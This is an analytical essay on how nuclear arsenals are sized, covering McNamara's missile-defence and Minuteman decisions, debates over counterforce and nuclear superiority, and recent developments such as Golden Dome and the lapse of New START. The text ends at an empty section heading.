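In 1966 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to start deploying Nike-X, a missile defense system that would use Spartan interceptors to hit warheads in space and short-range Sprints to stop the rest close to the cities. Congress had already provided about $168 million to prepare for production.

In his draft memorandum on forces for fiscal years 1968 to 1972, McNamara described three broad postures. The first was assured destruction alone. The second added a light damage-limiting programme against likely Soviet attacks and small Chinese ones. The third was a major programme to keep American deaths very low against the heaviest possible attack, whatever the Soviets did in response. He rejected the third because it would be very expensive and was "probably infeasible".

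McNamara's analysts also priced two packages of defences. Posture A would have put Sprint interceptors around 25 cities and added better bomber defences and more fallout shelters, for $10.3 billion on top of existing plans. Posture B would have defended about 50 cities much more heavily and cost $19.8 billion. In a companion memorandum on Nike-X, he projected American deaths from an all-out war in 1976.

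| US defences | Soviets strike first, no Soviet buildup | Soviets strike first, after Soviet buildup | US strikes first, no Soviet buildup | US strikes first, after Soviet buildup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing plans | 100 million | – | 80 million | – |
| Posture A | 15 million | 90 million | 15 million | 75 million |
| Posture B | 10 million | 75 million | 5 million | 70 million |

In this calculation, Posture A had 2,300 interceptors, and the Soviets answered it with 200 large mobile missiles that would cost about $10 billion over ten years. Posture B had 8,500 interceptors, and they answered it with 650 missiles that would cost about $20 billion over the same period. Each side would therefore spend roughly the same amount.

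McNamara concluded that the defences would not reduce the damage "in any meaningful sense", although by his own figures Posture B would still save 25 million Americans after the Soviet buildup. But he warned that the results were highly sensitive to small changes in the attack, and he left out deaths from firestorms and disease. He also assumed a Soviet buildup only large enough to restore the Soviets' ability to retaliate after an American first strike, so a larger one would have offset more of the defences' benefit. His conclusion depended on the Soviets responding, which he called a virtual certainty.

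The companion memorandum also has a table of cost-exchange ratios, which depend on how many Americans the Soviets thought they had to be able to kill. If 22 million was enough to deter the United States, one Soviet dollar cancelled four American dollars. At 33 million it cancelled two, and at 44 million the two sides paid the same. To threaten 66 million deaths, the Soviets had to spend $1.67 for every American dollar. The less damage a state needs to threaten, therefore, the less it has to spend to offset its rival's defences.

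These ratios probably understated the cost of defence. McNamara expected the final cost to be 50 to 100 percent higher than the estimates. He also expected people in unprotected places such as Alaska and Tampa to demand defences, and thought that a shield against the Soviet Union, once begun, would eventually cost about $40 billion over ten years.

McNamara was more favourable to a light system aimed at China, costing about $4 billion. An attack with 75 Chinese missiles was estimated to kill ten million Americans without the system and one million with it. China could in principle have overwhelmed this defence too, but he did not expect it to have many long-range missiles before the mid-1970s.

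### How a sufficiency policy added warheads

The Soviets were putting their own interceptors around Moscow and had begun a second defensive system, called Tallinn, across the northwest of the country. American intelligence agencies disagreed about whether Tallinn was meant to stop missiles or aircraft. In the same memorandum that rejected a major damage-limiting programme, McNamara recommended buying more warheads to get past these defences. He proposed putting Poseidon, a new missile with multiple warheads, on 31 submarines and replacing 400 of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles with a version that carried three warheads.

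The number of launchers hardly changed, but the number of warheads rose greatly. McNamara projected that in mid-1976, 1,683 American missiles would carry 6,931 warheads, against 1,083 to 1,608 warheads on Soviet missiles. He still thought returns began to diminish at 400 delivered warheads.

His reasoning was consistent with sufficiency, since the extra warheads were a margin against interception. He tested the force against a Soviet defence of more than 4,000 interceptors, which would have cost the Soviets the equivalent of $25 billion over five years. The size of the arsenal therefore depended on Soviet defences, even though the list of target cities did not.

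The arsenal also grew in response to interceptors that the Soviets never built. Tallinn turned out to be an anti-aircraft system. In 1972 the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each country to 200 interceptors, later reduced to 100. By then the United States had begun deploying its multiple warheads, and it continued to do so. McNamara had good reasons to plan ahead, since he expected only about two years' warning of a Soviet multiple-warhead programme and new American missiles took longer than that. But a government that plans against what its rival might build in five years can keep adding weapons even if the rival adds none.

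Soviet planners had a similar problem with the American force. McNamara told Johnson that the Soviets seemed to see it as a possible first-strike threat and were therefore putting small missiles in scattered, strengthened silos. He calculated that if the Soviets built their force around the SS-9 and the United States attacked it, a cautious Soviet planner would expect the surviving missiles to kill fewer than 10 percent of Americans. Missiles that the United States had bought for retaliation could also destroy silos, and the Soviets could not tell from the missiles which use the Americans intended.

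### Whether a retaliatory force can be safe for good

If a state could make its retaliatory force permanently safe, it would not need more weapons when a rival built up its forces. Strategists have argued about this since the 1960s. In Leitenberg's summary of the dispute as it stood in the mid-1980s, Paul Nitze, a veteran American arms negotiator, argued that the Soviets could destroy most American silos with a small part of their force. He thought that the president would then hold back from retaliating, because the Soviets would still have enough warheads to destroy American cities, and that this expectation alone would let the Soviets blackmail the United States in a crisis.

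Brodie, the physicist Richard Garwin, the former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and others replied that such an attack would not succeed. They argued that even if it did, no Soviet leader could count on the president doing nothing, so the United States needed only the certain ability to destroy Soviet society. Leitenberg thought most published estimates greatly exaggerated American losses because they left out doubts about how accurate missiles would be in a massive simultaneous launch. The victim might also fire its missiles before the warheads landed, so that the attacker destroyed only empty silos.

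The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984) that neither superpower could escape mutual vulnerability by buying better weapons. Similarly, Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter argued in 2016 that the United States would gain little from trying to keep the ability to destroy China's long-range missiles, because China could protect its ability to retaliate, and that the attempt would make crises more dangerous and relations worse.

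Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue the opposite in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). They say that states protect their weapons mainly by hardening and hiding them, and that accurate missiles and better sensors undermine both. By their calculation, the chance that one American submarine warhead would destroy a hardened silo rose from 9 percent in 1985 to 80 percent in 2017. Brendan Green argues in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) that Cold War leaders doubted that the nuclear stalemate was secure, and that this helps explain why they kept competing after they had what many theorists considered plenty of weapons.

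The Cold War record partly supports both sides. Leitenberg quotes Henry Kissinger's estimate that the Soviets had 60 or 70 truly strategic weapons during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, against about 2,000 American ones. The Soviets could not have been confident of retaliating with many of them. By the mid-1970s, they had removed most of the American advantage with more weapons, multiple warheads and stronger silos. The Soviets had to work for a survivable force, but they achieved one in about 15 years, although a richer rival was trying to prevent it.

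Oelrich's calculation for Russia shows how much the outcome of a first strike depends on the size of the force attacked. In it, a successful American strike left Russia with about 150 warheads. McKinzie and colleagues calculated in 2001 that it would take 124 delivered warheads to threaten a quarter of the American population. If four in five of the 150 worked, Russia would deliver 120. So even an attack that caught every submarine, bomber and mobile launcher would have left roughly enough for assured destruction.

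A small arsenal has much less margin. Oelrich noted that a strike that cut retaliation from 2,000 warheads to 1,000 might not be worth attempting, but that destroying almost all of a small force could look worthwhile. By the calculation above, 250 warheads would be enough to attack 100 silos and leave only about four intact. A government that stops at a small number therefore relies heavily on the enemy's inability to find its weapons.

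If Lieber, Press and Green are right, even a state that wants only to retaliate has to keep spending on protecting its forces, and AI-aided tracking of submarines and launchers could make it spend faster. Much of that spending would go on hiding places and warning systems, so the number of warheads need not grow. But a state that has to replace or relocate its forces every few years because its rival has found them again is still in an arms competition.

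### Golden Dome

The United States ended the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by withdrawing in 2002. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national defence against every kind of missile attack, from major powers as well as smaller ones. The programme, soon renamed Golden Dome, would include satellite-based interceptors to hit missiles as they climb. In May 2025 Trump said it would cost $175 billion and be finished in about three years. The official estimate is now $185 billion through 2035.

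The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system meeting the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The nonpartisan office designed its own example system because the Pentagon had published no detailed plan. It said the official plan may be more limited, or other parts of the defence budget may pay for some of it, according to Military Times' *Trump’s Golden Dome missile shield estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). General Michael Guetlein, who runs the Golden Dome programme, told Congress that outside estimators multiply the cost of an older system, and that Golden Dome will not work that way. He has also said that the satellite interceptors will not go into production if they prove unaffordable, according to MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*.

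The satellites account for about 60 percent of the budget office's total. A long-range missile climbs under power for only three to five minutes, so an interceptor has to be nearby when it launches, and satellites in low orbit spend most of their time over other parts of the world. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports the office's calculation that engaging ten missiles launched almost simultaneously would take 7,800 satellites. At that height the thin air drags them down after about five years, so the Pentagon would have to replace nearly 1,600 a year. The whole layer would cost about $720 billion over 20 years.

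That works out at $72 billion for each missile in the salvo. Even if a rival paid $1 billion for every extra missile, far more than such missiles normally cost, the defender would have to spend 72 times as much to counter it. The ratio could be better for the defender, because the same satellites could engage missiles launched later or from somewhere else, and cheaper rockets would lower the cost of the defence. But a rival chooses when and where to launch, and the cheapest way to counter this defence is to fire many missiles at once from one region.

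The budget office also found that its $1.2 trillion system could not cope with a large-scale Russian or Chinese attack. The Pentagon's first goal is now much smaller. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* describes a first stage, due in 2028, to deter a "decapitation" strike on American leaders or a limited attack by a rogue state. A second stage with newer technology is due in 2035. The first stage is close to the light defence that McNamara favoured. Both make economic sense because a defender can afford to stop only a small arsenal.

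Russia and China called the larger plan an obvious threat to strategic stability in a joint statement of May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Russia and China scold the United States over 'Golden Dome' plans*. They also complained that the United States had ignored the connection between offensive and defensive weapons in its plans. Both countries can overwhelm the shield in a first strike, but they also have to plan for retaliating after an American one. A defence that can stop ten missiles is nearly useless against 300, but it would stop most of the 12 that survive in the earlier calculation.

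It is too early to measure how far Golden Dome will change Russia's or China's forces, and both countries were modernising them before Trump announced it. There is some precedent for such an effect. In 2018 President Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo as answers to American missile defences, which then had only a few dozen interceptors able to reach long-range missiles. *Russia, China, US to Hold Dialogue on Reducing Nuclear Risks* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that the leaders of the three countries declared in November 2026 that they would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

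### Two large rivals at once

The lapse of New START in February 2026 gives American planners another reason to reconsider how many warheads they need. The treaty had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Japan Today's *Xi and Putin unite to criticize U.S* reports that Trump did not respond to a Russian proposal to keep the limits for another year. Some American politicians had argued that an extension would prevent the United States from responding to China's nuclear buildup.

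The commission that Congress set up to review American strategy had already taken a similar position in 2023. It wanted the United States to be ready for Russia and China at the same time, and to change its strategic forces partly because China's growing arsenal meant more targets. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, argued that year that the United States did not need to outnumber its competitors combined to deter them.

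The number of extra warheads a country needs to face a second rival depends on the task. To retaliate against cities, it needs enough to strike the second rival's cities as well. McKinzie and colleagues estimate that threatening a quarter of the population takes 51 delivered warheads for Russia and 368 for China, or 419 for both. These numbers don't rise when Russia or China builds another missile. A government that worries about China exploiting a war with Russia could hold all 368 warheads for China in reserve.

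Counterforce requires more warheads for each silo a rival builds. Under the earlier assumptions, holding 300 Chinese silos at risk takes 750 warheads, nearly half of what New START allowed for all purposes, and 600 silos would take 1,500. The extra warheads would also give Russia and China a reason to build more silos or deploy more road-mobile missiles.

A larger combined enemy force could weaken American retaliation if it destroyed more American weapons. But Russia already has the 1,000 warheads needed to attack the roughly 400 American missiles in silos at 2.5 warheads each. Chinese warheads would mostly fall on the same silos, ports and bomber bases. Submarines at sea carry a large part of the American force, and an enemy that doesn't know where they are can't destroy them by adding warheads.

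The commission did not say how many more warheads the United States should deploy. If the purpose is to target Chinese silos, the number will depend on how many silos China builds.

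## Whether a larger arsenal deters more or wins more

Every force requirement so far has come from a military task, such as destroying cities or silos. A government can accept those calculations and still want more weapons if it believes that the side with the larger arsenal faces fewer challenges and gets its way more often in a crisis. On that view, extra warheads bring political results even when no useful targets remain. If the belief is right, it damages the sizing and independence premises, because governments would have a good reason to build more than retaliation requires and to keep ahead of the rival's number.

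### The side that would suffer less

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig (2013) made the most developed case for this belief in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*. He began with the strategist Thomas Schelling's idea of brinkmanship. Few leaders would start an all-out nuclear war on purpose, but a leader can let a crisis grow more dangerous until the other side backs down. The state with more resolve, meaning that it will run more risk before giving way, tends to win.

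A simplified version of the model shows where the arsenals come in. Suppose a state gains *V* by winning a crisis, gains nothing by backing down, and loses *D* in a nuclear war. Standing firm at a probability *r* of war is worth (1 − *r*)*V* − *rD*, so it pays only while

*r* < *V* / (*V* + *D*)

If the war would be 99 times as bad as winning would be good, the state should accept a risk of up to 1 percent. Halving *D* or doubling *V* raises the limit to about 2 percent.

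Kroenig argues that *D* is smaller for the state with more weapons, because fewer warheads would land on it than on its opponent and it might be better able to limit the damage. The state that expects less damage can hold out longer, even if war would be a catastrophe for both.

McNamara's 1964 table gives a rough idea of how much extra weapons could change the limit on the risk Soviet leaders would run. Doubling the attack from 800 warheads to 1,600 raises Soviet deaths by about a quarter, from 94 million to 118 million. If Soviet leaders had judged a war only by its deaths, the extra 800 warheads would have cut the risk they were willing to run by about a fifth. Caring a quarter more about the issue in dispute would have offset that cut. If the leaders saw no practical difference between the two death tolls, the extra warheads would not have changed the risk they were willing to run.

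Jervis had argued in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979–80) that leaders would see no such difference. Once each side can destroy the other whatever the other does, he thought, fear of destruction makes deterrence "relatively easy", and the outcome of a crisis depends on how much each side cares about the issue. Differences in stakes can be much larger than a fifth. The United States cared far more than the Soviet Union about missiles in Cuba, 90 miles from Florida, and the Soviet Union probably cared more about keeping East Germany.

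When Kroenig extended his argument into a book, Charles Glaser opened the H-Diplo roundtable on it by questioning how Kroenig measured the damage from a nuclear attack. Kroenig counted the warheads a state could launch and the cities they would devastate. In Glaser's view, this did not overturn the standard analysis of superiority between states that can destroy each other. The disagreement is partly about psychology, and counting ruined cities can't show whether a president would act more boldly if he expected to lose 50 rather than 100.

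Both camps cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The United States had a huge lead in nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles. Nitze, who took part in the American deliberations, thought the lead had been important. McNamara, Bundy and four other former officials wrote in 1982 that the crisis had shown how little nuclear superiority mattered, and they credited American conventional strength in the Caribbean. Since the United States had both advantages, and also had more at stake, the crisis fits either explanation.

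### Opponents who may not share the same fears

Critics of minimum deterrence object to sufficiency for a different reason. In *How Much is Enough* (2010), a paper that shares its title with Enthoven and Smith's book, the strategist Keith Payne attacked McNamara's method of treating the force that could destroy a list of targets as enough to deter. Payne accepted that planners could estimate the destruction but denied that they could predict its effect on an opponent's decisions, because these depend on the opponent's values, goals, information and tolerance for risk.

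During the Cold War, the United States had one main opponent, which its officials studied for decades. Payne thought the method had become much less reliable once the country also had to deter smaller states and terrorist groups it understood poorly. Some leaders may care less about their cities than about their own survival and hold on power. Payne noted that several hostile governments were digging deep bunkers, some of which reportedly only nuclear weapons could destroy. A leader might also doubt that an American president would kill millions of civilians over a regional dispute, so a small, accurate weapon could be a more believable threat than a large one.

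Payne concluded that no number of nuclear weapons has a predictable link to deterrence. This counts equally against a policy of stopping at 300 and a claim that 3,000 would be safer. His argument supports having different kinds of weapons more than having many. His historical examples don't show that deterrence required a large arsenal either. Iraq's leaders seem to have held back their chemical and biological weapons in 1991 because they feared a nuclear response, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so a small American arsenal could have frightened them too. Payne also quoted a former head of the Indian army, who said that Pakistan's nuclear weapons had deterred India from attacking after the 2008 Mumbai terrorist attacks, when Pakistan had fewer than 100 warheads.

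Extended deterrence is a promise to use one's own forces, including nuclear weapons, to protect another country, and it is harder to believe than a promise to avenge an attack on oneself. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, later estimated that it took only 5 percent credibility to deter the Russians but 95 percent to reassure the Europeans. A government might therefore buy more weapons than it needs to deter its enemy, in order to reassure allies who count them.

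The historical evidence that larger arsenals protect allies is weak. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett studied 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which a state tried to deter an attack on another country. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), they concluded that seeking nuclear superiority was unlikely to be the best way to protect America or its friends. Many of their cases predate nuclear weapons, so the study is only indirect evidence about arsenal size.

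### Kroenig's 52 cases

Kroenig tested his theory on 20 international crises from a standard list, all those between 1945 and 2001 with at least two nuclear-armed participants. He called a state superior if it had more warheads than its opponent, and in other tests he used its share of the two sides' combined warheads. He counted a state as winning if the list's compilers judged that it had achieved its basic political goals. Stalemates and compromises counted as failures, and both sides could win or both could lose.

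The superior states won 14 times out of 26, or 54 percent, and the inferior states won four times out of 26, or 15 percent. If the cases were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 0.4 percent of the time. Superiority was still associated with winning after Kroenig used regressions to hold constant conventional power, political stakes, distance from the crisis, type of government, population, and whether each side had submarine-launched or mobile missiles.

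In the simple comparison, superior states are about 3.5 times as likely to win. Kroenig's regressions produced much larger figures: 17 times in the article and more than ten times in *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his later book that also uses 52 cases. Those multiples deserve little weight because the data contain only 18 wins and Kroenig considered about ten explanatory factors. Statisticians often want at least ten events per factor in a model of this kind, and with fewer, small changes can change the estimates a lot.

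The 52 cases also come from only 26 pairs of opponents, each counted from both sides. The dataset counts the Berlin Wall crisis of 1961 as a Soviet success, and pairing the Soviet Union with France, Britain and the United States turns that one success into three wins, two for the larger arsenal and one for the smaller. The United States and the Soviet Union were both involved in 13 of the 20 crises, and India and Pakistan account for another four. A statistical test that treats all these cases as independent will make the result look more certain than it is.

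Several outcomes are also debatable. The United States counts as the winner of the Cuban crisis, although Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey and publicly promised not to invade Cuba. If four of the 14 wins by superior states were recoded as failures, the probability of getting such a result by chance would rise from 0.4 percent to about 6 percent, just above the usual 5 percent threshold. The correlation may still be real, but a result that depends on how four cases are coded is weak evidence for buying thousands of warheads.

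Some of the wins also have little to do with nuclear weapons. By most estimates, the Soviet Union passed the United States in total warheads in about 1978. It invaded Afghanistan the next year and achieved its immediate goals, which counts as a win for the side with more warheads. But the United States had no intention of fighting for Afghanistan, and it is hard to believe that keeping its lead would have changed that.

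### Threats, disputes and other ways to measure

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a study published in the same journal issue as Kroenig's. They looked at compellence, the use of threats to make a state give something up or change what it is doing, whereas deterrence only discourages a state from acting. They theorized that compellent threats work best when the challenger could simply seize what it wants, or could carry out the threat without much damage to its own interests. Nuclear weapons are bad at taking territory, and using them would do enormous damage even to the user's interests.

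They collected more than 200 military threats of this kind made between 1918 and 2001. About one in five of the threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded, compared with about one in three of the others, and the nuclear states did no better after the two scholars allowed for other differences. They mainly compared states with and without nuclear weapons, while Kroenig compared nuclear states with each other. But if a nuclear monopoly over the target gives so little leverage, it would be odd for a lead over another nuclear power to give a lot. However, a state with a monopoly may often get what it wants without making an explicit threat, and the data would not include those successes.

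The relevant evidence for deterrence is how often states face challenges in the first place. Kroenig and Michael Weintraub examined 1,258 militarized disputes between 1945 and 2001, ranging from threats and mobilisations to war. Only 71 involved a nuclear-armed state challenging another. They found that a nuclear state with the smaller arsenal was about five and a half times as likely to face a challenge as one with a large share of the warheads. Erik Gartzke, Jeffrey Kaplow and Rupal Mehta counted delivery platforms instead of warheads, and found that states with more of them were challenged less but started more disputes themselves. So even if a larger arsenal discourages challenges, it may not make a state's relations more peaceful.

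A later study, *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, found no good evidence that a larger arsenal makes an opponent less likely to start a nuclear crisis, and the result held under several measures of the balance. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, a response to Kroenig, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev emphasized whether a state's weapons could survive an attack. That distinction could reconcile some of the results. A large lead could give real leverage over a state whose arsenal might not survive a first strike, such as China during its 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union, but gives almost none over a state with a secure arsenal.

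All of these studies need a measure of the nuclear balance. David Logan's *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (2022) argues that the usual one, a count of warheads, is poor because it leaves out other parts of a state's capability. In 1972, for instance, the first American-Soviet agreement on offensive weapons left the United States with 1,054 land-based missiles and the Soviet Union with about 1,600, while the United States was well ahead in warheads on its strategic missiles and bombers. A study of the crisis over the 1973 Middle East war would therefore rate the Soviet Union as superior if it counted missiles and inferior if it counted warheads.

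Logan also used archives and interviews to study how leaders saw the balance. American and Soviet leaders judged it inconsistently, and the two sides judged it in different ways. This is a problem for Kroenig's theory, in which a lead works by changing what leaders expect to suffer. If a president thinks he is behind, a scholar's finding that he was ahead explains little about his behaviour.

### Crises that never happened

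*Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of recent work on nuclear competition, notes that conventional war between nuclear-armed states has been exceedingly rare. Scholars therefore have few cases to study, and better statistics can't add more. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) points out that crises also differ in how much reason leaders have to use nuclear weapons first, from almost none to a strong one, and in how well they can control escalation. The average effect of superiority across all crises may not describe any particular crisis, which would help explain why some studies have found no effect, others a limited one, and others a substantial one.

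States also choose which crises to enter, and this can bias the data in either direction. If superiority helps, weaker states will avoid most confrontations and enter only those they care about intensely, such as a threat to their own territory. The weaker side will then be unusually determined in the crises that do happen and will win more often than its arsenal alone would suggest, so the data will understate the value of superiority. The data will overstate it if stronger states start crises only when the target cares little and they expect to win, because they will then win often for reasons unrelated to their warheads.

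Kroenig reported that his result held after he corrected for this problem. Such corrections work best when the researcher has a factor that affects whether a state enters a crisis but not who wins it. But almost anything that makes a state willing to enter a nuclear crisis, including its stakes, its allies and its army, also affects how well it does.

Together, the studies suggest that superiority may give a state a small advantage, particularly against a vulnerable opponent, but none of them shows that adding warheads to an already secure force would improve its results. They compare states that differ in many ways besides the size of their arsenals. A government deciding whether to build more warheads needs to know how the same state, with the same army and interests, would fare with 3,000 warheads instead of 1,000, and no crisis can be rerun to find out.

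### A lead that works only because people believe in it

A government might build past sufficiency even if it was sure that superiority had no military value. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that its rival believes in superiority and, once ahead, would provoke a crisis costing $500 billion. The expected loss from falling behind is $50 billion, so spending $20 billion to stay level looks sensible. The rival sees the new weapons, cannot tell whether they are meant to keep level or to get ahead, and does the same calculation. Both can keep building even if neither believes a lead is worth anything, as long as each suspects that the other does.

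Allies can have the same effect. If they see a government's shrinking share of the world's warheads as a sign of weakening commitment, the size of its arsenal matters to its alliances regardless of its effect in a war. A government that tells voters that falling behind is dangerous also gives rivals a reason to think they can intimidate it once it does fall behind.

Crises between nuclear powers are so rare that a leader can hold either view for years without seeing evidence that settles it. In 1974, after talks in Moscow, Henry Kissinger asked reporters what in the name of God strategic superiority was, and what anyone could do with it when arsenals were so large. Five years later, when he was out of office and the Soviet force had grown, he said the remark had come from fatigue and exasperation, not analysis.

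## Whether sufficiency stopped real buildups

A government that believed McNamara's damage table and wanted only to retaliate would have bought enough missiles to land a few hundred warheads after a Soviet attack, then stopped. The United States stopped adding missiles in 1967, when it had 1,710 in silos and submarines. Because the government has since released the memoranda in which its officials argued about that number, this is the best-documented case for testing whether governments size their forces to a task.

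### The Minuteman decision

The White House critic who asked in 1963 how much "assurance" was enough was almost certainly Carl Kaysen, an economist and deputy to Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser. The Office of the Historian's *October 1963*, a State Department list of documents from that month, includes a note from Kaysen to Bundy about McNamara's plans for strategic forces. A month later, in *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22*, Major W. Y. Smith of the White House staff also mentioned seeing Kaysen's comments.

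Kaysen was commenting on a plan for 1,200 Minuteman missiles by 1969 instead of the 950 already approved. The extra 250 would cost about $1 billion over five years and raise the share of Soviet citizens killed by only three to five percentage points. Kaysen thought 950 would do almost as well, but he did not press the point. In his note, published by the Office of the Historian, he wrote that the smaller force would save only $50 million in the next budget and would invite attacks from "Goldwaterism", the hawkish politics of Senator Barry Goldwater, who ran for president the following year.

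The planned force stayed close to 2,000 long-range missiles while the official rationale kept changing. Kaysen suggested that the planned numbers might be the smallest the armed services would accept. The list of military targets can't explain the goal, because the number of urgent Soviet military targets that American planners expected to face fell from 1,225 to 750 between the 1961 and 1963 plans.

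Gordon, the budget director, put the case more sharply that December. Under McNamara's own expected assumptions, the bombers, submarines and older missiles could kill half the Soviet population and destroy 57 percent of its industry without any Minuteman missiles. Even so, he asked only to postpone 50 missiles and slow the production of others. He listed three arguments against his proposal: estimates of Soviet strength were uncertain, the Joint Chiefs, except the Air Force's, had already agreed to McNamara's number, and Congress might reject a budget that, for the first time, did not enlarge the strategic forces.

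By the end of 1964 McNamara had settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The journalist David Halberstam later wrote that when Kennedy asked why the number had to be 950, McNamara answered that it was the smallest he could take to Congress without getting "murdered". A 1963 memorandum in the National Security Archive gives a more practical reason for planning 1,200. Crews could keep installing missiles without a break while the government waited for better intelligence.

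Diminishing returns still helped limit the buildup, since the armed services had wanted far more. The Air Force's plan for 1967 called for 2,600 Minuteman missiles. In 1961, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, McNamara compared his plan for 1,887 long-range missiles with the services' combined proposals for 3,569, which would cost about $10 billion more over five years. Either force would destroy 79 percent of Soviet urban industry on middling assumptions and 68 percent on pessimistic ones. The extra missiles would help only against military targets, raising the share of hardened Soviet silos destroyed from 7 to 25 percent on the middling assumptions.

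Taylor reported in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* that the services wanted more than the smaller plan provided, while a number of the president's staff thought even that plan was too big. The calculation helped McNamara refuse more than half of what the Air Force wanted, but he did not go as low as his critics thought it justified.

Smith objected that a falling return is still worth paying for until it drops below the cost, a point that applies to any argument from diminishing returns. He estimated that if the United States struck first, 450 more missiles would cost about $2.7 billion and save 45 million lives in America and Western Europe, or about $60 a life. Kaysen's figures were much less favourable, but $1 billion to save perhaps 3.5 million Americans is still only about $290 a life. Any government that believed these estimates would have bought the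 missiles. McNamara could treat the extra missiles as nearly worthless because he judged them mainly by assured destruction, where returns had already levelled off, and because he expected the Soviets to respond in ways that cancelled the lives saved.

### What levelled off and what did not

Smith's memorandum also lists planned Pentagon commitments to strategic offensive forces, which fell 42 percent, from $9.11 billion in fiscal 1962 to $8.53 billion in 1963, $7.53 billion in 1964, and $5.33 billion in 1965. Some of this decline would have happened whatever McNamara believed about sufficiency, because a missile costs much more to build and install than to maintain. His 1961 plan already called for spending to fall to $4.1 billion by 1967 while the missile force grew. Better evidence that sufficiency limited the buildup is that the government did not order another thousand launchers when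 the first thousand were finished.

The United States then kept 1,054 land-based missiles and 656 submarine missiles throughout the 1970s, but warhead totals changed. In the table below, the American figures up to 2020 are rounded official counts, and the Soviet and Russian figures are outside estimates. The 2026 figures come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. All figures exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

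| Year | United States | Soviet Union / Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| 1970 | 26,000 | 11,700 |
| 1980 | 24,100 | 30,700 |
| 1990 | 21,400 | 33,000 |
| 2000 | 10,600 | 12,200 |
| 2010 | 5,100 | 5,200 |
| 2020 | 3,750 | 4,300 |
| 2026 | 3,700 | 4,400 |

The American nuclear stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, the year the number of launchers levelled off, and then declined as the armed forces retired short-range weapons. But the number of strategic warheads, those that could reach the Soviet Union, rose from between 4,000 and 5,000 in 1970 to about 10,000 in 1980, as missiles with multiple warheads replaced older ones in the same silos and submarine tubes.

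The total explosive power of the American arsenal peaked at about 20,500 megatons in 1960 and had more than halved by 1970. The decline began before McNamara took office and came mostly from replacing huge bombs with smaller, more accurate warheads, so it is weak evidence of restraint, though it is sometimes cited as such. Because blast area grows only with the two-thirds power of yield, the area the arsenal could destroy fell much less than its total yield.

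The Soviet record is worse for the sufficiency argument. The Soviet Union had a little over 200 long-range land-based missiles in 1965 and about 1,600 in 1972, counting silos still under construction. Its leaders had good reason to catch up, since their earlier force might not have survived an American attack. But the warhead total kept rising after they had a secure force, to about 40,000 in 1986. John Hines, Ellis Mishulovich and John Shull interviewed former Soviet officials for the Pentagon in the early 1990s and concluded that the defence industry had used its political power to deliver more weapons than the armed forces asked for. Their finding contradicts the premise that states size their arsenals to military need.

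The world total also peaked in 1986, at about 70,300 warheads. Most of the reduction since then happened in the 1990s (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*). The number of large cities in Russia and the United States hardly changed between 1986 and 1996, so destroying them had not become easier, but the rivalry had ended. If saturation could stop a buildup while a rivalry continued, the decline should have started 20 years earlier.

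### Vietnam, treaties and the armed services

The cost of the Vietnam War, a rival explanation for the American halt, doesn't fit the dates very well. McNamara planned the fall in strategic spending in 1961 and fixed the Minuteman force at 1,000 in 1964, but American ground combat units did not arrive in Vietnam until March 1965. The war better explains why nobody restarted the buildup in the late 1960s, when Soviet missile numbers were rising fast and a president with a smaller war to pay for might have built more in response.

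The 1972 arms control agreement froze the number of missile launchers on both sides, but the American number had already stopped rising five years earlier. The agreement better explains why the Soviet launcher buildup stopped, since Soviet construction continued until the freeze. It did not limit warheads, so both governments could keep adding them to their permitted launchers.

Bargaining among the armed services explains more of the detail. In *The End of Overkill*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Friedman, Preble and Fay (2013) argue that the triad of bombers, land-based missiles and submarines grew out of competition between the Navy and the Air Force, and that officials supplied the strategic justifications afterwards. They want to abolish the bombers and land-based missiles, which they estimate would save about $20 billion a year, so they have a reason to favor this account.

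In their account, the Navy's idea of a small, survivable submarine force threatened the Air Force's main mission. One admiral wrote privately that the submarines should largely replace the bombers, though the head of the Navy assured others that he did not want to take over anyone's function. The Air Force had opposed any limited nuclear attack until about 1960. Once the submarines were established, the Navy's argument for a finite task led the Air Force to promote counterforce, a task with no fixed limit. Counterforce needed accurate weapons, which the Air Force had and the Navy lacked.

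By the mid-1960s the Air Force and Navy had stopped attacking each other's weapons and started defending all three parts of the nuclear force together. This helps explain why the force was larger than assured destruction required, but not why the Air Force got 1,000 Minuteman missiles instead of 2,600. McNamara needed a reason to refuse the larger number, and he used the argument that additional missiles would bring diminishing returns.

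### Where the saved effort went

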